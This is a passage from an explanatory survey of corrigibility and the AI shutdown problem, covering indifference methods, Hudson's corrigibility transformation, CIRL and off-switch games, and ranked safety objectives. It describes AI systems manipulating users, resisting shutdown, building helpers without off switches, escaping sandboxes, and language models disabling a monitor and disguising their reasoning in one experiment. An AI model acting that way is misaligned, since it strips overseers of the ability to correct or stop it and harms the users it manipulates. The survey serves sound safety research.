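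The idea generalises a proposal from the debate over nudges, which are small changes in how institutions present choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. By that standard, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is legitimate, because he would afterwards judge himself better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that people should have to endorse the nudge both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends this requirement to every state the AI could put the person in.

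This also gives a veto to versions of the person who may never exist. Suppose a maths tutor could turn a pupil into someone who hates maths and resents every lesson. The tutor has no plan to do so, but that pupil's scores still count and rule out the lessons. An AI that can change people in more ways has to satisfy more versions of them, so a more persuasive tutor may be allowed to give fewer lessons.

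ParetoUD can also allow influence that makes someone feel worse. In one of the paper's examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie rates this at least as highly as inaction, so ParetoUD allows it. But Charlie's own rating of his life drops from −1 to −5 per step, because he is now anxious and still misses his target. The model has no direct way to express a preference about how one's own preferences change, so no version's score accounts for the change in his state of mind. The paper lists this outcome as hard to assess.

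Inaction always passes ParetoUD because it is the baseline against which other policies are judged. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, ParetoUD makes the AI do nothing, although altered Bob rates that at −300 over three steps. That result depends on the choice of baseline, though most people will be happy with it. For some systems it isn't clear what inaction would be. A recommender has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues call their choice of news as the default "somewhat arbitrary". They also suggest that if only inaction passes, this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all.

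### The same numbers with a different story

None of the eight objectives does well in every case. Carroll and colleagues argue that a more sophisticated formula might not either, because the right answer may depend on factors that aren't inputs to the formula.

Diana is tired, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she rates inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she rates nudges at 100 and inaction at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. If the trainer does nothing, she ends up tired again.

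Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, and the actions work in the same way, so any rule based only on the model must treat the two alike. Yet many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, because they think her energised self represents her better. Others would call the nudge paternalistic, but the argument requires only that the two cases deserve different answers.

Pettigrew's own theory is that people whose values may change should decide by a weighted average of their different selves' utilities. If original Bob gets a weight of w and altered Bob gets 1 − w, doing nothing scores 10w − 100(1 − w) per step and showing conspiracies scores −100w + 100(1 − w). The AI therefore leaves Bob alone if w is above 20/31, or about 65%. It nudges Diana only if the weight on her tired self is below 65%. The theory can support both leaving Bob alone and nudging Diana, but only after someone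 has decided, for each story separately, which self deserves more weight.

Carroll and colleagues concede that the argument depends on how much the model leaves out. Bob's model doesn't record that conspiracy theories are mostly false, and Diana's doesn't record whether she hired the trainer. They reply that nobody will manage to write down everything that matters, least of all for a social media feed that could influence someone's hobbies, holidays and politics at once. This is a fair practical point, but the formal definition of deception already uses some of the missing facts, such as what is true and what each party believes. The argument counts against objectives based only on reward numbers, but it doesn't settle how well a model would work if it also recorded how each change came about.

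### Telling growth from distortion

Work since 2024 has mostly pursued this question of how a change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral judgements shift over time, and asks which of their judgements an AI should follow. If someone's later answers reflect better-formed preferences, the AI should ideally account for the change. But its designers might want to ignore a change if the person was no longer deliberating over all the information they had. The two kinds of change could look the same in a file of ratings, so the paper concludes that designers need to understand what caused the change. Methods that treat inconsistent feedback as noise also depend on knowing the cause.

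Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the DR-MDP and go further in doubting that people have settled preferences. They describe preferences as layered, from short-term wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. On this view, Alice may not have changed when she asked for fast food, because she can crave it and still be committed to her health. They also stress that asking people what they want can change the answer. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its mortality rate, though the probabilities were the same. This is a problem for the DR-MDP, which assumes that every version's reward function is known. Carroll and colleagues make that assumption deliberately, to show that choosing between versions is hard even with full knowledge.

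Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how a person's preferences develop over time. That development should stay coherent, have the person's endorsement on reflection, rest on good information, be protected from manipulation by limits, and leave the person more capable. These criteria can distinguish the two stories with identical numbers. Altered Bob might well endorse his new views on reflection, but they don't rest on good information, whereas nothing in Diana's story suggests that anyone has misled her. The criteria also allow deliberate influence, which Kanwal and Tran point out is normal in moral education and anti-smoking campaigns. But a designer who adopts them has to define manipulation before the AI can stay within the limits, and so still has to choose among competing definitions, such as hidden influence and bypassed reason.

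Designers can't expect the problem to fade as assistants get better at serving people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that people are more likely to trust a strongly aligned model, and that a trusted model is more likely to shape its user's values. Alice would probably listen more to an assistant that has served her well for years than to one that kept getting her orders wrong, so the reliable assistant is much better placed to talk her out of her diet. The paper also rejects freezing preferences as they are, for reasons it considers already established in the philosophy of preference change.

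## Removing the incentive to influence a shutdown instruction

Researchers have not settled on a formula for deciding which of Bob's changing preferences an AI should serve. A narrower aim is to protect a single choice from the AI's influence, and they usually study the choice of whether to shut the AI down.

As in the one-sided chatbot model, an obedient chatbot that gets more reward for carrying on than for shutting down has an incentive to talk users out of stopping it. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 if it carries on and 0 if it shuts down. Cutting the share of users who ask it to stop from 50% to 10% would raise its average reward from 5 to 9.

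A benevolent goal doesn't remove the incentive to influence a shutdown instruction. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an AI that treats its goal as settled loses something whenever people might override it. If the goal is human welfare, the AI has no reason to kill the people who can shut it down, but it may still gain by making sure they never do.

A designer could give the chatbot a reward for shutting down. With a reward of 6, it still loses 4 by shutting down, so it gains by preventing requests. With a reward of 14, it gains by provoking them, perhaps by insulting people. Only a reward of exactly 10 leaves it with no preference. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with a story about someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the explosives or the person, but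 an AI that didn't mind the explosion would have no reason to. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) uses the name "indifference" for a family of methods that adjust an agent's rewards so that, for example, it doesn't try to change the probability of some event.

### Utility indifference

Carey and Everitt write utility indifference as an algorithm that takes two reward functions. The normal reward, R₁, scores the AI's task and applies if the person says to carry on (H = 1). The shutdown reward, R₀, applies if the person asks for shutdown (H = 0). For example, R₀ could be 0 if everything has stopped and −k if anything is still running.

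Let A be the average normal reward when the person says to carry on, B the average shutdown reward when they say to stop, and p the probability that they say to carry on. If the designer adds a compensating reward f after a shutdown request, the AI expects

pA + (1 − p)(B + f).

The AI gains nothing by changing p if both instructions are worth the same to it, which requires B + f = A. The compensation is therefore

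f = A − B = E[R₁ | H=1] − E[R₀ | H=0],

and the AI's expected total is simply A. To apply this, the algorithm

1. works out, for each possible first decision, the AI's best response to either instruction;
2. uses those responses to calculate f for that first decision; and
3. chooses the policy with the highest expected value of H·R₁ + (1 − H)(R₀ + f).

For the chatbot, A = 10 and B = 0, so f = 10 and its expected value is 10 whatever p is. The compensation depends only on the first decision, so the AI can't change it later. Once someone has asked it to stop, it can only affect whether it incurs the penalty k, so it shuts down to avoid the penalty.

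The last step in the preprint of Carey and Everitt's paper mistakenly adds f to the normal reward when, by the definition of f, it should add f to the shutdown reward. As written, the step would give the chatbot 10 in compensation after a shutdown request and another 10 for carrying on anyway. Its expected total would be 10p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 10p, so it would provoke shutdown requests and then ignore them. The corrected version fits the paper's own description of the agent's behavior and the formula in *Indifference utility functions*, a post that adds the compensation to the utility function the AI is switching *to*.

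The corrected version removes the AI's incentive to change how often it is shut down, but it can still leave an incentive to change when. A is an average over the cases in which the person says to carry on, and the AI may be able to influence which cases those are. Suppose an accounting assistant earns 10 in a busy month and 2 in a slow one, and half of all months are slow. If the owner's shutdown requests have nothing to do with the workload, A is 6. If the assistant pesters the owner in slow months until they switch it off, A is 10.

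### Successors that nobody can switch off

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference, with a large enough k, produces a policy that obeys every shutdown request people actually make, ensures vigilance and is cautious (Proposition 16). The proof needs four conditions:

- every first decision that maximises A leaves the person vigilant;
- after any such decision, the AI is still able to obey;
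- under every policy, each instruction has some chance of occurring; and
- every policy is cautious.

An AI can lose the ability to obey a shutdown instruction by building helpers that no one can shut down. Suppose it can build a helper with an off switch, which earns a reward of 10, or one without an off switch, which earns 12 but keeps running even when told to stop.

| | Off switch | No off switch |
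|---|---|---|
| Reward if told to carry on (A) | 10 | 12 |
| Reward if told to stop (B) | 0 | −k |
| Compensation (f = A − B) | 10 | 12 + k |
| **Total under utility indifference (A)** | 10 | 12 |
| **Total under causal indifference (A + B)** | 10 | 12 − k |

Under utility indifference, the AI favours the helper without a shutdown switch. Raising the penalty doesn't help because the compensation fully offsets it. The compensation is meant to make the AI indifferent to a shutdown request, but it also removes any preference for being able to comply with one.

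### Causal indifference

The last row of the table comes from a method that Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, who proposed it in 2016. Causal indifference takes the same two reward functions but needs no compensation. It chooses the policy that maximises

E[R₁ | do(H=1)] + E[R₀ | do(H=0)].

The AI plans for two imagined worlds, one where the person's instruction is fixed as "carry on" and one where it is fixed as "shut down". The AI can't change the instruction in either world, so it gains nothing by trying. It still has to do well in both, and the helper without a switch scores −k in the second, so the AI builds the helper with a switch once k is above 2. This method is a special case of a path-specific objective, which gives the AI no credit for effects that pass through a chosen causal path, here the path from its first decision to the instruction.

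Causal indifference also removes the assistant's incentive to pester its owner. It forces the instruction to be "carry on" in slow months as well as busy ones, so the normal reward averages 6 with or without the pestering.

Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference works under weaker conditions than utility indifference (Proposition 17). At least one obedient policy must exist, whereas utility indifference needs obedience to remain possible after every first decision it might favour. For all large enough k, the optimal policies must also ensure vigilance and be cautious. The result is also stronger, since the policy is fully shutdown instructable. It obeys even a request that would never normally occur, because the do(H=0) term scores its response to forced requests.

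The formula gives the two worlds equal weight, however rare shutdown requests are. The AI above gives up 2 units of reward to build a helper with a switch, even if only one owner in a million would use it. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* describes a variant that weights the two instructions by how likely each would be if the AI did nothing. The AI can't change those odds by acting, so it still gains nothing by influencing the request. But in the one-in-a-million case, the penalty would count for only a millionth of its size, and the designer would have to set k at about 2 million to get the switch built.

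### An indifferent AI that manipulates

Both propositions assume that an indifferent AI leaves people vigilant, but whether it does is much of what a designer would want to find out. The assumption fails in Carey and Everitt's Example 25.

Half of a chatbot's users like the conversation and half would rather stop. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate them, users ask it to stop exactly when they would rather stop. If it does, half of those who would rather stop fail to ask. The chatbot's normal reward is 1 for carrying on, plus a bonus γ > 0 for manipulating, perhaps because it uses flattery and flattered users spend more money. After a shutdown request, it receives a penalty for carrying on.

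Under utility indifference, the chatbot maximises its normal reward given that the person says to carry on. This reward is 1 + γ if it manipulates the person and 1 if it doesn't. Under causal indifference, it gets the same rewards in the "carry on" world, and it avoids the penalty in the "shut down" world by shutting down. Under both algorithms, the chatbot therefore manipulates the person and then obeys whatever they say.

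| User | Probability | Utility if left alone | Utility if manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the conversation | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Would rather stop, and would ask even if manipulated | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Would rather stop, but wouldn't ask if manipulated | 1/4 | 0 | −3 |
| **Expected utility** | | 1/2 | −1/4 |

Switching the chatbot off for everyone would give 0, so people would be better off without it. (The equations printed with the example contain slips. With s = 1 for carrying on and l = 1 for someone who likes the conversation, the printed utility is s(3l − 4), which would make the conversation bad for everybody. Swapping the digits to s(4l − 3) gives the −1/4 that Carey and Everitt report. The table also follows their description of how people respond to manipulation, which the printed equation for the request contradicts.)

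The chatbot manipulates people to get the bonus, not to avoid shutdown. The missing shutdown requests are a side effect that doesn't reduce its reward. If γ were even slightly negative, neither algorithm would manipulate people. Indifference removes the incentive to manipulate people to avoid shutdown, but leaves other incentives for manipulation in place.

It also gives the AI no reason to tell people what they need to know, and vigilance often depends on the AI informing them. Suppose the chatbot has a fault, and warning users about it would reduce the chatbot's reward by 0.01. The warning would lead some users to switch the chatbot off, but the chatbot is now indifferent to that. It would lose 0.01 by giving the warning and gain nothing, so it doesn't give it.

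### The corrigibility transformation

Indifference as Carey and Everitt describe it covers a single instruction, but people may want to interrupt a system at any point, or change its goal and let it continue. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied repeated interruptions in 2016 under the name "safe interruptibility". As Hudson explains in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), they proposed a policy that pursues the original goal until it receives a shutdown signal, then shuts down. Their approach needs a model whose states include neither the agent nor the shutdown signals, so it can't be used for an AI that can reason about its own off switch.

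Hudson proposes a way to modify the AI's goal itself, which consists of a reward function and a discount factor for future rewards. Shutting the AI down counts as an update to its goal. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would always be the same even if updates sent through designated channels were guaranteed not to change the goal. An AI with a corrigible goal therefore does nothing just to avoid those updates.

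The transformation turns an ordinary goal into a corrigible one in four steps:

1. Give the AI a free way to refuse updates. Each action now comes in two versions, one that refuses any update arriving while the AI acts and one that accepts it.
2. Predict how well each action would serve the original goal in the long run if the AI refused updates.
3. Reward the action by that prediction *whether or not* the AI refuses, and add a bonus δ if it accepts.
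4. Pay the reward as soon as the AI has chosen, before it acts, and make it care only about this immediate payment.

In Hudson's example, an AI in a gridworld (a simulated world of square tiles) has to cross a tile to reach its target, and crossing it may trigger a shutdown request. The AI can take a detour to press a button that disables the tile. Suppose the target is worth 25 by the direct route and 20 by the detour, the tile triggers a request 90% of the time, and δ = 8.

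| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 25 | 25 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 2.5 | 25 + 8 = 33 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 20 | 20 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 20 | 20 + 8 = 28 |

Under the original goal, the AI does best by refusing. If the designer simply banned refusals, the AI's best remaining choice would be to press the button, with a value of 20 against 2.5. Under the transformed goal, the AI does best by going directly to the target and accepting shutdown. It never chooses the free refusal, which is included so that the prediction in step 2 treats the detour as a waste of time.

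Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. Until someone requests an update, the AI also performs as well on the original goal as it would have without the transformation. That would be an advantage, since *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that technical strategies for the shutdown problem sometimes carry a high "safety tax", or loss of performance. The proof assumes that the world's response depends on the AI's actions and not on its goal. The AI must also lose something by blocking updates. If pressing the button took no time, the AI would do equally well either way and might press it.

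### Gridworld and language-model experiments

Hudson first tested the transformation in a gridworld with two tiles that each had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down. Only one was a designated shutdown channel. The agent was supposed to accept shutdown from that tile and disable the other. Hudson trained small neural networks in five ways, with 64 runs for each. These were the results with both tiles active:

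| Training | Accepted designated shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| Small reward for accepting | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| Large reward for accepting | 9.4% | 75.0% | 10.9% |
| Refusing not possible | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 0% | 3.1% |

The acceptance rate of 89.1% is close to the maximum possible, because the tile triggers only 90% of the time. The agents that couldn't refuse mostly found the button instead, as expected from the reward calculation. A large enough reward for accepting shutdown was also predicted to make agents step back onto the tile until it triggered, but none did.

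In a second gridworld, agents collected fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a new policy, which picked only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, agents with the transformed goal accepted an update in 97.7% of episodes, compared with 5.1% for standard training. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking 0.33 pieces per episode instead of 7.8, and also picked fewer ripe pieces. A large reward for accepting updates did almost as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful (96.4%), but worse where it was scarce (74.4%, compared with 95.0%).

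In the third experiment, Hudson gave three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them to cheat. A monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it caught them cheating. When the prompt offered a command to switch the monitor off, the models used it 73.4% of the time on average, and they tried to disguise their reasoning in 17.3% of the cases where they cheated. With a version of the transformation written into the prompt, those figures fell to 1.0% and 0.1%, and the models cheated about as often as before.

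The fall from 73.4% to 1.0% is weak evidence for the theory. The new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so they may simply have followed that instruction. The fall in disguised reasoning is more interesting, because every version of the prompt, including the new one, told the models that disguise could help them avoid detection. Hudson's proposed mechanism is that a model that acts as though nobody is watching has no need to hide its reasoning. But the new prompt also dropped the instruction to avoid getting caught, which may explain some of the fall. Nearly all of the fall in disguised reasoning came from Kimi-K2.5, which went from 46.6% to 0.2%, and the other two models had rarely disguised their reasoning before. The experiment didn't test Hudson's expectation that models will learn the behaviour more robustly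 if developers apply the transformation in training.

### What the base goal still has to supply

Hudson says that the transformation provides obedience, and leaves vigilance and caution to the goal it starts from.

Removing this incentive does not stop the flattering chatbot from manipulating people. Suppose the base goal is its normal reward, which is 1 for carrying on plus γ for manipulating. If the chatbot refused all updates, manipulating would earn 1 + γ and leaving people alone would earn 1. The transformed goal keeps this ranking, so the chatbot manipulates people and then accepts any shutdown request that still arrives. The person's expected utility is again −1/4. To prevent this, the designer would need a base goal that already penalizes the manipulation.

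An AI given the basic transformation would also build the helper without an off switch, since a switch has no value to an AI that refuses updates. Hudson's recursive version lets the AI refuse updates on behalf of its helpers too, and subtracts a large penalty for creating any agent that isn't corrigible in the same way. The penalty requires a list of actions that create such agents. Hudson assumes the list exists, and suggests that for now designers could approximate it as any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This approximation would omit hiring an existing AI service that ignores instructions.

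Hudson adds that an AI may do a lot of damage before anyone asks it to stop, or may prevent shutdown by accident while pursuing something else. The definition of a corrigible goal covers only what the AI does because it would rather avoid an update.

### Making shutdown the goal

All these methods rely on someone to request the shutdown. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that people may misjudge a powerful AI, or keep it running because it is useful. He considers giving the AI shutdown as its primary goal and useful work as its second choice. Such an AI would shut itself down if it were powerful enough to reach the off switch, and would otherwise do the work. This design abandons the rule that an AI shouldn't try to cause its own shutdown, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes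 in its statement of the problem.

The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can reach), with the off switch between them. The designers would make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, and the inner one weak enough that an AI with any capability they find worrying could escape it. For example, they could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could then achieve its primary goal of being shut down at once, and would have no need to do anything else with that access. To catch an AI that is good at manipulating people, they could add puzzles about what other people are thinking, as long as solving the puzzles is easier than manipulating a real person.

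Conitzer says that the basic argument is far from conclusive. Before shutting down, the AI might build other systems to make sure it stays off, or rearrange the world so that its plan can't fail. An AI trained to complete every objective it receives might finish the work first, even if it is clearly instructed to shut down quickly. If the AI keeps shutting down before it has done anything useful, its owners may also defeat the purpose by strengthening the inner sandbox until a dangerous AI can no longer get out of it.

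An AI designed to seek its own shutdown as a safety measure could also succeed much too late. It might fail to reach the switch for years while people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. If it then found a way, the shutdown itself could be a disaster, even though the AI did what its designers asked.

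## Learning the person's values, or imposing control as a constraint

An AI that is indifferent to shutdown has no incentive to prevent a shutdown request or to help the person make the right one. Researchers have proposed two ways to change this. One is to make the person's own utility the AI's goal while leaving it unsure what they value, so that it needs the information in their decisions. The other is to let the designer pick any reward and then rule out every policy that takes control away from the person.

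### Why an unsure AI might wait

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in 2016. In CIRL, the AI tries to maximise the person's utility without knowing what the person values. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for what those values might be, and revises it by watching what the person does.

The same group's 2017 off-switch game shows why such an AI might accept shutdown. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the AI off.

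Suppose a travel assistant has found a non-refundable trip. It estimates a 60% chance that its user wants the trip, making it worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that she doesn't, making it worth −10. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant lets her decide, and she knows whether she wants the trip, she allows the booking only if she does. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than booking at once.

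The gain shrinks if she makes mistakes. Let p be the assistant's probability that she wants the trip, and e the chance that she gives the wrong answer. Waiting for her answer is worth 10(p − e) and booking without asking is worth 10(2p − 1), so waiting is better exactly when e < 1 − p, meaning she is less likely to answer wrongly than the assistant is to be wrong if it books. The more confident the assistant is that she wants the trip, the fewer mistakes she can make before it stops asking her. At p = 0.6 it asks as long as her error rate is below 40%, but at p = 0.99 an error rate of 2% is enough to make it book without asking.

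### When the prior is wrong

This might be acceptable if the assistant's confidence were always justified. Suppose its prior gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance that she doesn't want the trip, but she doesn't, and it knows that 5% of her answers are mistakes. She tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she doesn't want the trip rises to about 1.9%, so the assistant concludes that she probably made a mistake and books the trip. If she had repeated herself, and her mistakes were independent, the probability would have reached 27% after the second request and 87% after the third, when the assistant would have stopped. If the prior probability had been zero, no number of requests would have stopped it.

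In a 2018 paper, Carey argued against relying on CIRL with an inaccurate prior. Carey and Everitt point out that an inaccurate prior undermines the use of instructions to correct important errors in a CIRL agent. The person's request to stop is supposed to correct the assistant's mistake about her, but the same mistake leads the assistant to dismiss the request.

Carey and Everitt prove that CIRL is shutdown aligned under four conditions (Proposition 18). When the AI responds to a shutdown request, it must know the person's values, know all the other information the person had, and be able to shut down. The person must also never ask for shutdown when continuing would be better. Their earlier theorem shows that an aligned AI unsure of the person's values has to obey, and they combine the two results to explain how CIRL can lead to obedience.

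The two results hardly ever apply together, though. The theorem requires that, whatever the AI has observed, shutdown might still be the better option. An AI that knows the person's values and information can work out which option is better, so it has no such uncertainty. Both sets of conditions can hold only if nobody ever asks the AI to stop.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

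The original off-switch game assumes the person knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI may then avoid shutdown even when assisting a perfectly rational person, with both playing optimally.

To see how, suppose the travel assistant can see how good an offer is and the woman can see how busy her week is. The four combinations are equally likely, and booking is worth this much to her:

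| | Free week | Busy week |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional offer | 10 | 4 |
| Ordinary offer | 2 | −8 |

If the assistant always asks, without describing the offer, she says yes in a free week, when a trip is worth 6 on average, and no in a busy week, when it is worth −2. Her expected payoff is (10 + 2)/4 = 3. If the assistant books exceptional offers without asking and asks only about ordinary ones, her expected payoff is (10 + 4 + 2 + 0)/4 = 4. So under the plan that is best for her, the assistant sometimes denies her the chance to stop it, because in a busy week she would turn down an exceptional trip worth 4.

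The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell her about the offer. If it can describe the offer fully, it can always ask and she still gets 4. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* also finds that *limited* communication can make an AI defer less. Here is a case with three equally likely trips, which only the assistant can see, and four equally likely situations, which only the woman knows:

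| | Wants sun | Wants snow | Wants quiet | Is ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 8 | −6 | 1 | −20 |
| Skiing | −6 | 8 | 1 | −20 |
| Tour of coast and mountains, free to cancel if ill | 10 | 10 | −6 | 0 |

If the assistant can only ask "Shall I book the trip?", its best policy is to ask every time. She says yes if she wants sun or snow, for an average payoff of 24/12 = 2. If it can also attach one of two labels to the question, its best policy is to use one label for the beach and the other for skiing, and to book the tour without asking. This gives an average of (9 + 9 + 14)/12 ≈ 2.67. Asking about all three trips would force two of them to share a label, and would give an average of at most 31/12 ≈ 2.58. Better communication raises her average payoff, but if she wants quiet, the assistant may now book her on a tour without asking.

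Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wants to protect. In the model, the assistant's probabilities are correct and the person does better on average. If the probabilities were wrong, asking her could have revealed the error.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the off-switch game to repeated play, so that both sides can learn when a question is worth asking. At each step the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. They prove that if the AI benefits from acting alone more often, doing so can't harm the person, provided that asking carries a penalty and the game is a "Markov potential game". In such a game, whenever one player alone changes policy, a single shared quantity changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

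Overman and Bayati tested the idea in a gridworld with lava, where the overseer knew nothing about the task and could only substitute a random safe move. The agent learned to ask near the lava and finished its task without touching it. In a second test, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, the method reduced safety violations, although a language model played both the person and the AI. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions of their proof as requirements that the designer must meet by setting the costs and penalties. If the AI wrongly decides not to ask, the person in this game can't overrule it.

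### Manipulating people and decoding the answer

A CIRL agent benefits from good information about the person, but it doesn't need honest requests to get it. In the chatbot model, leaving people alone and obeying them scores 1/2, and so does getting them to reverse their requests and then doing the opposite of what they ask. Carey and Everitt's Example 26 adds a small benefit from manipulation, which is enough to make the manipulative policy score higher.

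An AI can stop (option 0) or provide one of two services (options 1 and 2), and the person is equally likely to want any of the three. Stopping is worth 0 to them. A service is worth 1 if it is the option they want and −1 if it isn't. If the AI manipulates them, they ask for 1 when they want 0, 2 when they want 1, and 0 when they want 2. Manipulation also adds a small bonus δ if the AI provides a service, perhaps because a misleading menu is quicker to get through.

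An AI that knows this rule can manipulate people and then decode their requests by moving back one step. But it might be dealing with a different kind of person, whom manipulation moves two steps along the cycle. Decoding with the wrong rule gives these results:

| Policy | Wants 0 | Wants 1 | Wants 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, obey | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Manipulate, decode with the right rule | 0 | 1 + δ | 1 + δ | just over 2/3 |
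| Manipulate, decode with the wrong rule | −1 + δ | −1 + δ | 0 | just over −2/3 |

(Carey and Everitt's text says that the second kind of person reports accurately even when manipulated, whereas their caption says that manipulation changes the request "differently". Only the caption fits the policy they give for this person, which adds one to the request, because that recovers what the person wants only if manipulation has already added two. The formula in Carey's thesis agrees with the caption. The printed utility function also sets δ to 1, which would give 4/3 for decoding correctly and 0 for decoding wrongly. The reported −2/3 needs a negligible bonus.)

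Honesty works with both kinds of person, because people who haven't been manipulated say what they want. Manipulation risks a loss of about 4/3 for a gain of about 2δ/3, so with δ = 0.1 the AI manipulates only if it is more than 95% sure that it knows the rule. Carey and Everitt say that it only has to think one rule more probable than the other, but that isn't enough when the bonus is this small. The danger therefore comes from an overconfident AI, as it did with the travel assistant, but here the AI is overconfident about how people respond to it.

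Even when the AI decodes correctly, it doesn't obey. If a toddler presses "stop", the AI interprets this as a request for option 2 and carries on.

### Control as a constraint

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm imposes control as a constraint. The designer can choose any reward R, and the AI picks the policy that maximises E[R] among those that are shutdown instructable, meaning obedient, cautious and certain to leave the person vigilant. If any such policy exists, the algorithm returns one (Proposition 19), so the person's expected utility is at least 0. The proof takes one line because the algorithm considers only policies that meet the definition.

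The constraints rule out the flattering chatbot's policy of manipulating people and then obeying them, which both indifference methods failed to stop, because it violates vigilance. The chatbot gets 1 for carrying on plus a bonus γ for manipulating. If γ is below 1/2, its best permitted policy is to leave people alone and obey them, which raises their expected utility from −1/4 to 1/2. If γ is above 1/2, it does better by manipulating everyone and then shutting down whatever they say. The constraints permit this because nobody needs to ask for a shutdown that will happen anyway. People's expected utility is then 0, which the guarantee allows.

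A more serious problem is that vigilance and caution both refer to U, the person's true utility. To check whether someone should have asked for shutdown, the algorithm has to know how good or bad it would be for them if the AI carried on. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who knew U could build an AI to maximise it and would have little need for instructions. Instructions could still help if the person's values changed. But people want to be able to correct an AI largely because its designers may have got U wrong.

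They therefore suggest approximations that don't need all of U. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the person, or designers could train the AI to spell out the plan's consequences. Indifference methods could remove some incentives to lie, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might detect lies. For caution, designers could penalise large or irreversible effects, as attainable utility preservation does. Obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values, though the AI still needs an accurate concept of shutdown.

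Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short of vigilance with probability 1. A mistake in the approximation can also bring back the original problem. Suppose the designer, in estimating U, wrongly concludes that flattered users who would rather stop lose nothing by continuing. Under that estimate, those users need not ask for shutdown, so manipulating and then obeying passes the vigilance check. The chatbot then chooses this policy for the bonus, which leaves people at −1/4 again.

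### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) tries to avoid this circularity by rewarding things a designer could measure without knowing the person's utility. The AI plays a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which it can also send messages, and it has five objectives in order of priority. The last column gives weights that satisfy the paper's conditions when the task is worth between −1 and 1 and any avoidable impact scores the full −1.

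| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or switching off without it | 7 |
| Access to the switch | Minus any change in the chance that the off switch works | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 if any is false | 4 |
| Low impact | Between −1 and 0, depending on how far other possible goals are affected | 3 |
| The task | Usefulness, within fixed limits | 1 |

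The AI maximises the weighted sum, and the weights are far enough apart that the lower objectives can't outweigh deference. Acting without approval changes the deference score from +7 to −7, a loss of 14. The AI could gain at most 13 from the other objectives (8 for truthfulness, 3 for low impact and 2 for the task), so it waits for approval. Nayebi uses the same kind of argument to show that the AI tells the truth and avoids unnecessary impact, and then does the task as well as it can within those limits (Theorem 1).

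The result holds no matter how irrational the person is or who has private information, because the AI gets points for waiting whether or not waiting leads to a better decision. Nayebi's travel assistant would therefore ask about exceptional offers too. If it could truthfully tell the woman that an offer was exceptional, she would still get her 4.

An AI that always waits for approval can still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, the AI's action is worth −2 to the person and shutdown is worth −1, but the person approves everything and so gets −2. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi assumes that the person is vigilant and that shutdown is safe on average, then applies Carey and Everitt's result. The five objectives provide only obedience, so vigilance and safe shutdown must be secured by other means.

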